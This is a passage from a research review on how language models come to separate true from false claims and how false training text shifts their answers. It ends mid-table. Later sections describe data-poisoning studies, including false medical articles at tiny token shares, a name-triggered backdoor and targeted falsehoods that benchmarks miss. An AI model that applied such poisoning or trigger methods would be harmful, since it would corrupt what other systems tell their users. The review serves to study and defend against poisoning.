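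The model can infer the bit from the first statement. If y differs from g(x), the text is false. If they match, the text is almost certainly true, since a random draw matches g(x) with probability only 1/A. This helps the model predict the second statement because one bit governs both. If the generator decided the truth of each statement separately, there would be no gain.

### How a single layer checks a statement

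Ravfogel and colleagues found that a very simple model can carry out this check. Its one attention layer averages information from the tokens so far, and a normalisation step then divides each hidden state by its length. In the simplest version, each subject, position and possible prediction has its own coordinate in the hidden state.

Training teaches the layer to convert each token into a small sum. Writing [France] for the coordinate of the subject "capital of France", and using 3 for all the multipliers to keep the arithmetic easy, the sums look like this:

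- capital of France → −3 [France] + 3 [predict Paris]
- Paris → +3 [France] − 3 [predict Paris]
- Rome → +3 [Italy] − 3 [predict Rome]

The first line stores a fact, because the subject raises the score of its correct attribute. The attribute's own line has the opposite signs. If the text says "capital of France, Paris", the two lines therefore cancel completely. If it says "capital of France, Rome", nothing cancels and four terms remain:

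−3 [France] + 3 [Italy] + 3 [predict Paris] − 3 [predict Rome].

The model then reaches the second subject, Churchill's nationality. Averaging over three tokens turns each 3 into a 1. The hidden state contains the stored answer [predict British] and a marker for the third position, each of size 1. If the first statement was true, the hidden state contains only these two terms, so its length is √(1 + 1) = √2. If the first statement was false, it also contains the four leftover terms, so its length is √6.

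Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. Dividing by the length leaves [predict British] at 0.71 after the true statement and 0.41 after the false one. After the false statement, [predict Paris] is also at 0.41, because nothing has cancelled it. The model then scales these scores up and converts them into probabilities. With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, as in the simplest version, "British" gets about 94% after "Paris" but only about 35% after "Rome". (These figures leave out a term that raises all attributes equally.)

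The same division creates a truth direction. Before normalisation, the position marker is 1 in both cases. Afterwards it is 0.71 for true statements and 0.41 for false ones, so a linear probe that reads only this coordinate can separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate them using the hidden state at the first attribute, because the leftover terms of different false statements point in different directions, so that false statements surround the true ones.

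### First the facts, then the truth bit

A model needs to know the facts before it can check a statement against them, and it learns to do the two in that order. In their main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, and trained all the model's weights. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, the model had memorised the correct attributes. It then predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false texts, where that prediction was usually wrong. At around 7,500 batches, after nearly a million texts, a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false statement.

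The model learned to separate true from false later when false texts were rarer, but it still did so when they made up one text in a thousand. It never learned to do so without false texts, which is consistent with the zero gain in prediction at ρ = 1. The simplest version, with its attention fixed, learned the separation from true texts alone, so a prediction gain isn't necessary. A model that could adjust its attention learned to ignore the first statement instead.

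The team repeated the experiment in ordinary language with CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims and false alternatives. They joined two random claims of the same kind, such as where people work, and made sure that both were true or both false, so the mixing was across documents, as in the toy world. Small transformers trained on these pairs again memorised the facts first and separated true from false later, almost perfectly in the last layer by the end of training. Each model saw only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether a direction learned from claims about workplaces would also separate true from false claims about languages or birthplaces.

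In all these experiments, the model treats the attribute it sees most often for a subject as the true one. Even at ρ = 0.5, the correct attribute is by far the most frequent, because the false ones are spread over hundreds of alternatives. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested what happens when the false answers are not spread out in this way. He trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so true and false were again mixed across documents. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of all the errors his generator could produce, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A share of 50% means the model merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data.

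When the wrong solutions contained random errors, the correct solution's share was 59% for the largest of Krestnikov's four main models (86 million parameters), while the smaller models showed no preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. He had expected models to disfavor random errors because they are harder to compress than a rule, but two experiments designed to confirm this did not. Frequent exposure to a coherent falsehood could still give a model a stored "fact" to check other statements against.

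### Signs of the same process in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. They gave each checkpoint three factual statements, either all true or all false, and had it complete a fourth. The uncertainty gap in the table is how much more the model spread its probability over different tokens after a false context than after a true one.

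| Training step | Correct completions | Uncertainty gap | AUROC of a probe for the truth of the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

In Pythia, memorisation rises first and levels off, while the uncertainty gap keeps growing. The phases overlap far more than in the toy model, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. The separation builds up gradually over many layers, and the team found no evidence that normalisation creates it. The toy model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, but Pythia's probably arose differently.

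Progress on harder claims is not always steady. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of the open model OLMo3 some obviously true and false claims, labeled as such. They then asked the checkpoints to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions. The ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true came and went between checkpoints, although scores on standard tests were stable. The study compared the probabilities of the possible answers and didn't use probes, so the model's internal separation of true from false may have been steadier than its answers.

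Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a finished model, Llama-3-8B, on statements about which language a person speaks. The probability it gave to the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false statements of this kind than after two true ones. This could mean that the model had learned that false statements follow false ones, or that it was simply continuing a pattern in its input, in which every person so far had been given the wrong language.

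A steering test gives some evidence that truth is involved. A linear classifier separated true statements from false ones in the model's middle and later layers with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then steered the model much as Marks and Tegmark had, adding a truth direction, scaled to three times its length, to the hidden states at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, so the truth direction affects how the model continues a misleading text.

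However, context that has no bearing on a claim's truth can also shift the readings of truth probes. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed different text before a claim and read probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models. The readings responded to sentences that supported or contradicted the claim, as they should, but often also to unrelated sentences and strings of random characters. The tests on Pythia, OLMo3, Llama and OLMo all examined how models handle text in their input, and none varied how true and false claims were mixed in training.

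A single truth bit also can't explain how truth directions in real models vary with the kind of claim. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that directions for factual claims emerge in earlier layers than those for reasoning tasks.

### Do false claims cluster in real documents?

The argument depends on false claims tending to appear together in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues support this with MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators labelled every mention of an event by whether it happened. They used the 71,274 mentions in its training portion that had a definite label, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.00090, about twice as high. The share of certain-false mentions also varied 23% more between articles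 than chance would predict.

This argument needs a label for whether a claim is true, but the label it uses records whether the text says an event happened. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who created the labels in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to rely only on the text and ignore outside knowledge. The label that Ravfogel and colleagues call certain-false marks events that the document says did not happen, with cues such as "did not", "prevent" or "cannot". One of their examples is a driver who braked but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" counts as certain-false, even though the sentence may be accurate.

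In the flood at Esterby, where nobody died, this would reverse the labels. An annotator would mark the drowning certain-true in the false sentence "Two residents drowned", which presents it as a fact, and certain-false in the true sentence "Nobody drowned".

The guidelines also treat the document as the standard source and label events reported from another person's point of view as merely possible. Ravfogel and colleagues discarded the events labeled possible, and with them many of the claims most likely to be disputed. The documents themselves probably contain few falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled the collection for *MAVEN*, took them from Wikipedia.

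Events that did not happen could cluster simply because an article about a failed attack or a cancelled tournament will mention several of them. The annotation rules add to this clustering. If one event did not happen, annotators also had to mark the events listed as its preconditions as not having happened, so one label can lead to others in the same article.

Even if the labels did measure truth, they would cluster only weakly within articles. When one mention is certain-false, the chance that another from the same article is too is 0.00090/0.0209, or 4.3%. That is about double the overall rate of 2.09%, but the other mention is still almost certain to be labelled true. In the terms of the toy world, knowing one mention's label would save a model about 0.0003 bits in predicting another's, compared with about 0.15 bits if all the labels in an article always agreed. A model could gather more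 evidence from the 24 or so such mentions in a real article, but the clustering is still far from the perfect agreement that the toy world assumes.

The MAVEN-FACT figures are therefore evidence about how articles report events that did not happen, not about how true and false claims are mixed within or across documents. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis may still be right, since some websites are unreliable. Testing it would require checking the claims in a large sample of documents against outside sources, then measuring whether false claims appear in the same document more often than expected by chance.

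## What happens to that separation when true and false claims are interleaved?

Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a model learns to separate true from false claims if it has memorised facts and the truth of neighbouring claims is correlated. Random interleaving removes that correlation. A coherent falsehood interferes with the memorised facts instead if it appears as often as the truth, because the model then stores two answers to the same question. There is much more evidence about coherent falsehoods than about interleaving.

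### How fast the incentive shrinks

Let T be 1 if one claim in a document is true and 0 if it is false, and let T′ be the same for a later claim. Ravfogel and colleagues assume throughout that T and T′ match. The calculation below extends their setup to documents in which the two can differ. It was worked out for this report and is not a published experiment.

Suppose a model has memorised the correct attribute of every subject and expects the later claim to be true with probability p. Its best strategy is to give the correct attribute a probability of p and to spread the rest evenly over the false ones. If there are many possible attributes, A in total, and the model's expectation is accurate, its average loss on the later claim is

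H(p) + (1 − p) log₂ A bits.

The second term is the cost of not knowing which false attribute the text will contain, and checking the earlier claim doesn't reduce it on average. The check only reduces the uncertainty about whether the later claim is true, from H(T′) to H(T′ | T). The gain from tracking truth is therefore

H(T′) − H(T′ | T) = I(T; T′),

the mutual information of T and T′. If they always match, this equals the H(ρ) of the toy world. If half of all claims are true and two claims in a document match with probability q, it equals 1 − H(q):

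| Chance that two claims match (q) | Gain from tracking truth |
|---|---|
| 1 (each document is all true or all false) | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.53 bits |
| 0.75 | 0.19 bits |
| 0.6 | 0.03 bits |
| 0.5 (random interleaving) | 0 bits |

The gain falls quickly at first. Almost half of it is gone when two claims match 90% of the time, and about four-fifths is gone when they match 75% of the time.

The gain rises again below 0.5. If a document strictly alternates between true and false claims, neighbouring claims never match and the gain is a full bit. A list of myths, each followed by its correction, comes close to strict alternation, so it rewards a model for tracking truth even though it mixes true and false claims. The claims in such lists also tend to have labels, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that models could use the labels on fact-checking sites to group true and false statements. An experimenter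 who wants to remove the incentive therefore has to put the claims in random order and leave out the labels.

### A document's reliability and a claim's truth

Weak correlations can add up when a document makes many claims. Suppose half of the documents in a collection come from careful writers, who get each claim right with probability 0.75, and half from careless writers, who get each claim right with probability 0.25. Two claims in the same document then match with probability

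0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625,

and checking one claim gains the model only 0.05 bits on the next. After five claims, however, it has a fair idea of which kind of writer it is dealing with, and the gain on the next claim is 0.13 bits. After ten it is 0.16. It can never exceed 0.19 bits, the value for a model that knows the kind of writer for certain. Over a document of 20 claims the savings total about 2.8 bits, so even this loose clustering could reward a model for checking claims.

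Now suppose that every writer gets each claim right with probability 0.75, independently of the others. The model learns to give the correct attribute a probability of about 75%, and it can't do better because even 20 checked claims don't help predict whether the next one is true. When the share of false claims is steady, a model can learn how reliable a document is but can't tell which of its claims are false.

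A model could therefore represent both the truth of a claim and the reliability of the document that contains it. In an article by a careful writer, a representation of reliability would be high for all 20 claims, including the five or so that are false, while a representation of truth would differ between the true and false claims. The model needs to check individual claims to work out a document's reliability from its content, but not if the author's name or style already indicates reliability, as the names did in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic data.

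In the toy world, a document's claims are either all true or all false, so the two kinds of representation agree. A probe that separates the documents could be detecting either one. The same problem affects the probes on Pythia, which Ravfogel and colleagues fitted to predict whether the surrounding context was true. A researcher would have to test a probe on true and false claims from the same document to find out which representation it detects.

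### Why the separation might survive

The separation can remain even when a model has no incentive to track truth. The simplest toy model, with its attention fixed, learned the separation even from text that was entirely true, where tracking truth has no benefit.

Ravfogel and colleagues' mathematical analysis of the first three training steps suggests why. When the model predicts Churchill's nationality, its stored answer for France competes with its stored answer for Churchill. Training reduces this competition by making "Paris" cancel the stored answer that "capital of France" brought up, which always works when all the text is true. In "capital of France, Rome", the cancellation fails, and this failure marks the claim as false. The marker is thus a by-product of clearing away facts the model no longer needs.

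In the same analysis, false texts in the training data contribute almost nothing to these first steps because their random attributes average out. This suggests that the simplified model would also learn the separation from randomly interleaved claims, though nobody appears to have tested this. If half the claims are true, a quarter of the pairs consist of two true claims, and those could train the cancellation.

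The result depends on fixed attention. The model that could adjust its attention removed the competition by ignoring the earlier claim, which is simpler than cancelling, and no separation formed. In randomly interleaved text, as in all-true text, the earlier claim doesn't help predict the later one, so a small model with adjustable attention would probably learn to ignore it there too.

Large language models can't ignore earlier sentences so easily, because those sentences help them predict later ones. The first sentence about the flood in Esterby, for instance, helps to predict the names and topics in the rest of the article. Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that real claims constrain each other in ways that their toy world leaves out. For example, a person can't be both alive and dead. An article that falsely reports two drownings may well mention a funeral later, and a model can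 predict this better by retaining the earlier claim, without checking whether it is true. Information about earlier claims will therefore be present in a large model's hidden states, but it is uncertain whether the model will compare those claims with the facts it has stored.

It may also matter when a model encounters mixed documents. After ordinary pretraining, a model already has a truth direction. Suppose it expects neighbouring claims to match 90% of the time, and developers then train it on randomly interleaved text, where they match half of the time. Its expectations now cost it

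−½ log₂ 0.9 − ½ log₂ 0.1 − 1 ≈ 0.74 bits

per claim, compared with ignoring the earlier claim. Further training would therefore change its predictions. The model could avoid the cost by no longer letting the truth of one claim affect its confidence in the next, while its hidden states went on separating true claims from false ones. In that case the probabilities it gives to answers would change and probe readings would not. This is also an inference, since none of Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments deliberately mixed true and false claims within a document.

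### The nearest experiment

No published experiment appears to vary how often the claims within a document match in truth value. The closest is the arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues, which varied whether an author who was right about some operators was also right about others. Each text contained a single equation, so the experiment mixed true and false claims across documents rather than within them.

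Probes generalized better to new operators when some authors were truthful about everything, whether the data contained 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators. When each author was truthful about a different set of operators, the scores also varied more from run to run. Joshi and colleagues think probes generalize arbitrarily in that case because the data contains no general distinction between truthful and untruthful authors.

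This supports the idea that a general truth signal becomes less dependable when the truth of different claims is less correlated. But it isn't a test of random interleaving, because each author was consistently right about the same operators, so the model could memorise which ones. The probes also predicted whether an answer the model had yet to give would be true, which depends on the author. They didn't test whether the model could recognise a false claim in a text it had read.

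### Random errors and consistent false rules

Random interleaving leaves the memorised facts intact as long as the false claims vary. But if half of the claims about the capital of France name Paris and half name Rome, the model has no single most common answer to compare claims with.

Krestnikov used maths problems to compare the two cases. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution is to multiply out the bracket to get 6x + 15, then subtract 4x to get 2x + 15. A solution with a random error has one wrong step and might end with 2x + 11. With a coherent false rule, the same mistake appears in every problem of a given type. One such rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives 2x + 5.

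The main experiment used 5,000 problems, each with a correct and a wrong solution in separate texts, so it mixed true and false answers across documents. A solution with one wrong step also mixes true and false claims within a single document, but Krestnikov didn't compare such errors with the same errors presented alone.

### Why comparing pairs overstates the preference for truth

Researchers usually test whether a model favors the truth by comparing the probability it assigns to the correct solution with the probability it assigns to one wrong solution. This test is misleading if the wrong solution can take several forms, because they divide the probability of a wrong answer among them. For example, a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data might give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of five wrong answers 10%. The correct answer wins every comparison,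 with 83% of the probability in each pair, even though the model is just as likely to give a wrong answer as the correct one.

This is why Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together. The largest of his four main models assigned the correct solution 59.0% of the probability in that comparison. When it compared the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, it assigned the correct solution the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs, and an average of 77.6% of the probability within a pair. Comparing pairs therefore overstates the excess over 50% by a factor of three to four.

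Krestnikov ran a second version in which each problem appeared only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution. The table gives the correct solution's share of the probability, in percent.

| Parameters | Random errors, each problem solved both ways | Random errors, each problem solved once | One false rule, each problem solved once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 50.2 | 47.3 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 57.6 | 49.2 |
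| 26 million | 44.1 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 59.4 | 50.1 |

A share below 50% may reflect a lack of ability rather than a preference for false answers, because a model that can't do the arithmetic spreads its probability over many wrong answers, whatever it has been taught. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no wrong solutions, the smallest gave the correct solution a share of only 64.1%. The largest gave it 99.7%, so its 59.0% is much easier to interpret.

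With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the models didn't favour the truth over the main coherent false rules at any size. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the truth, the smallest model followed the majority. With 60% of the solutions false, it preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. Random errors had less influence. With four different random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the frequencies would give the correct one 20%, but the largest model gave it 36.1%.

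Larger models of a different design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results. The correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a single false rule. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names, dates and numbers according to one fixed scheme. Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in 46% to 49% of comparisons. Vote-splitting can't distort this result because the scheme gives each paragraph just one false version.

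### What the models wrote

A language model that always writes its most probable answer can benefit from vote-splitting too. If it assigns 40% probability to the correct answer and 10% to each of six wrong answers, it will answer correctly every time, even though the wrong answers total 60%.

Krestnikov had the models solve 500 problems in this way. After training on random errors, the largest model solved 52.8% of them, compared with 35.5% after training on a coherent false rule. There was a gap at every size, including sizes at which the probabilities in the main experiment showed no sign of a preference for the truth. So the conclusion about what these models believe depends on the measure. Coherent falsehoods harmed the models' written answers much more than random errors did, but the difference in the correct solution's share of the probability was only about nine points at the largest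 size and unclear at smaller sizes.

The results also explain why false claims that agree with each other are more dangerous than the same number of unrelated ones. If fifty websites each give a different false cause for the flood in Esterby, the true cause can still be the most common answer, but it may not be if all fifty blame the mayor.

### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of Krestnikov's study, published in March 2026, argued that the preference for the truth grows as the false system becomes more complicated. The current version, from November 2026, withdraws that claim. It also withdraws the claims that models actively disfavour correct answers after training on a coherent false rule and that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

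One of the experiments behind the first claim used between one and ten false rules and chose one at random for each problem. More rules make the false system more complicated, and the smallest model gave the correct solution the higher probability in more pairs, from 79% with two rules to 90% with ten. But the correct solution's share of the total probability fell from 48% to 39%. The apparent preference for the simpler system came entirely from comparing the correct solution with one wrong answer at a time, because adding rules spread the probability over more possible wrong answers.

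### False answers that a model can predict

Random errors take more forms than coherent rules, and a model can't predict which form will appear. To test predictability separately, Krestnikov kept the set of possible false answers fixed and varied the method of choosing among them for the training data.

The false answer was the correct product plus one of ten offsets. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset to use. For 17 × 6, if the offset for 7 were 4, the false answer would be 106 instead of 102. In harder versions, the offset depended on the last digits of two or three numbers added together. Another version used all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned to predict which offset it used. The table shows the results for a model with 474 million parameters.

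| How the training data chose the false answer | Correct answer's share against all possible false answers | Correct answer's share against the chosen false answer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | – |
| From all the numbers in the problem | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | 91.6% |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 65.1% |

The last column shows how well the model had learned to predict the false answer. If it could not predict which of the ten offsets would be used, the correct answer would get about 91% of the probability in the pair. If it could predict the offset perfectly and otherwise copied the training frequencies, the correct answer would get 50%. The model had therefore partly learned the one-digit version and barely learned the others. The last three rows make the fairest comparison because the version that uses all the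 numbers has a larger set of false answers than the table of ten.

Once the model could predict the false answer, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%. The pattern held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. At that size, the share was 56.6% against random errors and 43.7% in the one-digit version.

The model still gave the correct answer nearly twice the probability of the false answer chosen by the rule, so the result doesn't show that it came to believe the rule. Together, the two measures imply that the model put roughly 43% of the probability on the correct answer, 24% on the chosen false answer, and the remaining third on other false answers. The model may have moved towards the false rule, or it may have become less confident in general. Krestnikov can't tell which, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities and the versions used different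 problems.

Propaganda is often predictable in this sense. A government that blames every disaster on the same enemy gives a model an easy rule to learn, whereas one that picks a new culprit each time doesn't. If the maths results carry over, a model would have more trouble favouring the truth over the predictable version. Krestnikov doesn't claim this about commercial models, which are far larger than his and learn from much more varied text.

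### A consistent error that models did disfavour

One result doesn't fit the contrast between random and coherent falsehoods. To test whether false rules are harder to learn when they require a model to store more, Krestnikov built rules with 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. The simplest rule corrupted only one step of a derivation, always in the same way. The other experiments suggest that the correct solution should have received about half of the probability, but it received 55.6% in the largest model and 57.5%, 63.0% and 62.6% in the smaller ones.

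The usual sources of error don't explain this. The correct and false solutions were almost exactly the same length, and the rule allowed only one false answer per problem, so support for the false answer wasn't divided among several alternatives. Weakness at arithmetic would lower the correct solution's share, not raise it. Consistency alone therefore doesn't guarantee that even these small models will favour a falsehood as much as the truth. Krestnikov leaves open which properties of a false rule determine whether a model disfavours it.

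### Probabilities without probes

Krestnikov measured the probabilities the models gave to solutions and the solutions they wrote, but not their hidden states, so his experiments can't show whether the models separated true solutions from false ones internally. A share of 50% could come from a model that represents the two systems separately and chooses between them at random, or from one that doesn't represent the difference. The first is plausible because Joshi and colleagues' probes recovered both the true and the false answer from a single hidden state.

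Krestnikov deleted the weights of the models he trained on rented and shared computers, including all those above 100 million parameters in the one-digit experiment. He kept the weights of 218 smaller runs, among them the models that saw each maths problem only once and those trained on altered Wikipedia paragraphs. Researchers could fit probes to these models to test whether a coherent false rule weakens the internal separation as much as it weakens the preference for correct answers.

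## How much false text changes a model's answers, and which parts of a half-true story does it keep?

Krestnikov trained his models from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge for false text to displace. When a model has already been trained, its training data has usually included the correct version of a well-known fact many times. If it is then trained on a false version, the amount of false text needed to change its answers depends on what else the new training data contains.

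### From a tenth of the passages to all of them

Churina and colleagues continued pretraining four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible false alternative and generated passages in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic papers. In the false passages, for example, the capital of France is Marseille and hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. Each model was trained on nearly 50,000 passages, about 900 per fact. At a poison ratio of 0.1, about 90 of those 900 would be false.

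At that ratio, 5% to 9% of the models' written answers matched the false version. The share rose to between 27% and 33% at a ratio of 0.5, and to more than 55% at 0.9 and 1.0, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25% and 35% of the total, so the false answers replaced correct ones. With equal numbers of true and false passages, between a third and a half of the unambiguous answers were false, so the models' original pretraining gave the true version a modest advantage at best.

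The experiment mixed true and false claims across documents. Some false passages also contain accurate details (one says the supposed ball is made of vulcanised rubber, as pucks are), but the researchers didn't vary these. Almost all the training data consisted of passages about the test facts. A developer updating a model on new web pages would mix the same passages with much more text on other subjects, so a ratio of 0.1 here doesn't correspond to a web where a tenth of all pages are false.

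The team computed the models' log-likelihood preference for each fact throughout training and counted how many preferences had turned negative. The count tended to stay level for a long stretch and then jump. With only false passages, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The count can exaggerate how abruptly the preferences flipped, because a preference that slides steadily from +10 to −10 changes the count only when it crosses zero.

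### Where in the model the false answer appears

To find out which layers were involved, the team used the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final layer's hidden state into scores for the possible next tokens. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer, to show roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the score for the first token of the false answer from the score for the first token of the true one.

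The average difference in the last of the 3-billion-parameter model's 36 layers was between +3 and +4 at a poison ratio of 0.1, −1.5 at 0.5, −4.5 at 0.9 and −7.3 at 1.0. At ratios of 0.5 and above, most of the shift towards the false answer happened in the last dozen layers. When asked for the fastest animal, one poisoned model favoured "cheetah" until about layer 28 and "tiger" from there on. The layer at which the false answer took over varied between facts, and "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9.

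Churina and colleagues suggest that poisoning may leave the stored fact largely intact and damage the final stage, where the model settles on an answer. The readings from earlier layers are weak evidence for this. Averaged over all 52 facts, the difference in the middle layers was close to zero, so those layers did not clearly favour the true answer. In the cheetah example, the lens favoured "cheetah" by about 18 before the first layer had run. At that point the last token's hidden state contains nothing about the rest of the question, so the reading can't reflect knowledge of animals. Probes fitted to the middle layers would be a better test.

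The team also tried to reverse the damage with activation patching. They ran the same question through a clean model and a poisoned one, copied the clean model's hidden state at the last token of the question into the poisoned model at a chosen layer, and let the poisoned model finish. This restored the preference for the true answer in at most 56.8% of cases. Patching worked best in the late layers, but the test somewhat favours those layers because a later patch leaves the poisoned model less to compute. The stronger the preference for the false answer had become, the less patching helped.

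The false answers also affected the models' explanations. Early in training, a poisoned model that gave helium's atomic number as 4 explained that helium has four protons. Later checkpoints kept the false answers but often could no longer explain them. One wrote "5 × 6 = 25" ten times in a row. Scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, also fell sharply, but they fell far less when the team trained on unpoisoned passages. At high doses, then, some of the change in answers may come from general damage to the model.

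### One token in 100,000

Other researchers measure the dose as a share of all training text, which gives much smaller numbers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a large public training collection, with false medical articles written by GPT-3.5. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made a model more likely to repeat medical errors, as judged by people who read its output. For vaccines, this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The news site TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this dose, though a model of the same size trained without the false articles would presumably have made some of those mistakes too.

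The lowest dose in Churina and colleagues' experiment was a tenth of all the training text, 10,000 times as much. The two figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. If P is the amount of false text about a subject, T the amount of true text about it and N the size of the whole collection, then

share of the collection = P / N, and poison ratio = P / (P + T),

assuming that the texts are of similar length. One million false tokens are always 0.001% of a collection of 100 billion, but the poison ratio depends on how much accurate text there is about the subject:

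| Accurate text about the subject | Poison ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 0.1% |
| 10 million tokens | 9% |
| 1 million tokens | 50% |
| 100,000 tokens | 91% |

These amounts are illustrative, but medical subjects do differ widely in how often they appear in training data. The supplement to Alber and colleagues' paper shows that, of the medical concepts the team searched for in The Pile, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. The same number of false articles would therefore give a rarely mentioned drug a much higher poison ratio than a frequently mentioned disease. The team added whole articles, so this study also mixed true and false claims across documents.

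*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that false or slanted comparisons inserted during pretraining still biased models' responses after alignment training. Graf and colleagues later reused some of the same pairs of companies and found that most of the effect on probabilities faded after instruction tuning.

Adding clean text to poisoned training data sometimes strengthens the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, finetuned on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the finetuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. In the first set of lists, the name and the task always appeared together, so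 nothing indicated which mattered, whereas the clean lists had the task without Michael's name. When the researchers removed the names, the effect disappeared. The model had learned a triggered behaviour rather than a false belief. Answering Michael in German doesn't involve treating any claim as true, while a model that believes the mayor of Esterby ordered the gates left open should say so to any user who asks. The experiment mixed poisoned and clean examples across training texts, and it doesn't show that accurate articles would strengthen a false claim.

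### Why the benchmarks missed it

Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned models scored the same as clean models on the standard tests for medical language models, including licensing exam questions. A broad test can easily miss a targeted falsehood because few of the questions concern the falsehood's topic.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents that place the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. In 12 direct tests of the spleen's location, the model gave the false answer a higher probability every time. They then gave the model MMLU, a widely used test in which only six of the 14,042 questions mention the spleen. Two of the six ask where it is, and the model answered both correctly.

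The model trained on false documents scored 69.3% overall, compared with 69.6% for a model trained on true versions of the same documents. The original model, without this extra training, scored 77.4%. Nearly all of the eight-point drop therefore came from the extra training itself rather than from the misinformation.

### Checking answers one claim at a time

Alber and colleagues propose checking individual claims in a model's output. GPT-4 breaks a passage into triplets, such as "aspirin / may treat / hemorrhagic stroke". A program then looks for each triplet in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical relationships, and flags those it can't find. It allows for synonyms, and it reverses the result if the claim contains a negation such as "does not treat". Because the program checks each claim separately, it can flag a false one even when the sentences around it are accurate. The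 page-level filters that developers use on training data can miss such a claim.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Combined with the overall accuracy of 78.1% given in the supplement, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. But if only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, roughly one flag in nine would be correct at the same error rates.

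The team also tried to repair the models in three ways: adding a warning to the prompt, adding relevant medical abstracts to the prompt, and finetuning on medical questions and answers. None reduced harmful output significantly. But these models had no training in following instructions, so warnings and abstracts might help an ordinary chatbot more.

### A false answer that seldom reaches a decision

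All these studies judge a model by its answers about the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a false answer changes a decision that depends on it. They continued training eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on short statements about capitals. One version of each model was trained on true statements and another on false ones such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 added statements for each chosen country. Each statement was a separate document, so the mixing was across documents.

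The decision was a guessing game with eight cities, including the true capital, the false one from training and six others. The model was not shown this list. It answered seven questions, each asking whether the country's capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule then picked the city that best fit the answers. In three of the questions, the named cities included both the true and false capitals or neither. In the other four, they included only one of the two, and the false capital could beat the true one only if at least three of those four answers favoured it, or if two did and it won a tie-break. Because the rule never changed, any difference in the picks must come from the model's answers.

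In the direct test, the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about the country's capital and compared the probabilities it gave the two cities. The table shows the average results in percent.

| Model | Prefers the false capital directly, after false training | Picks it in the game, after true training | Picks it in the game, after false training | Picks the true capital, after true training | Picks the true capital, after false training |
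|---|---|---|---|---|---|
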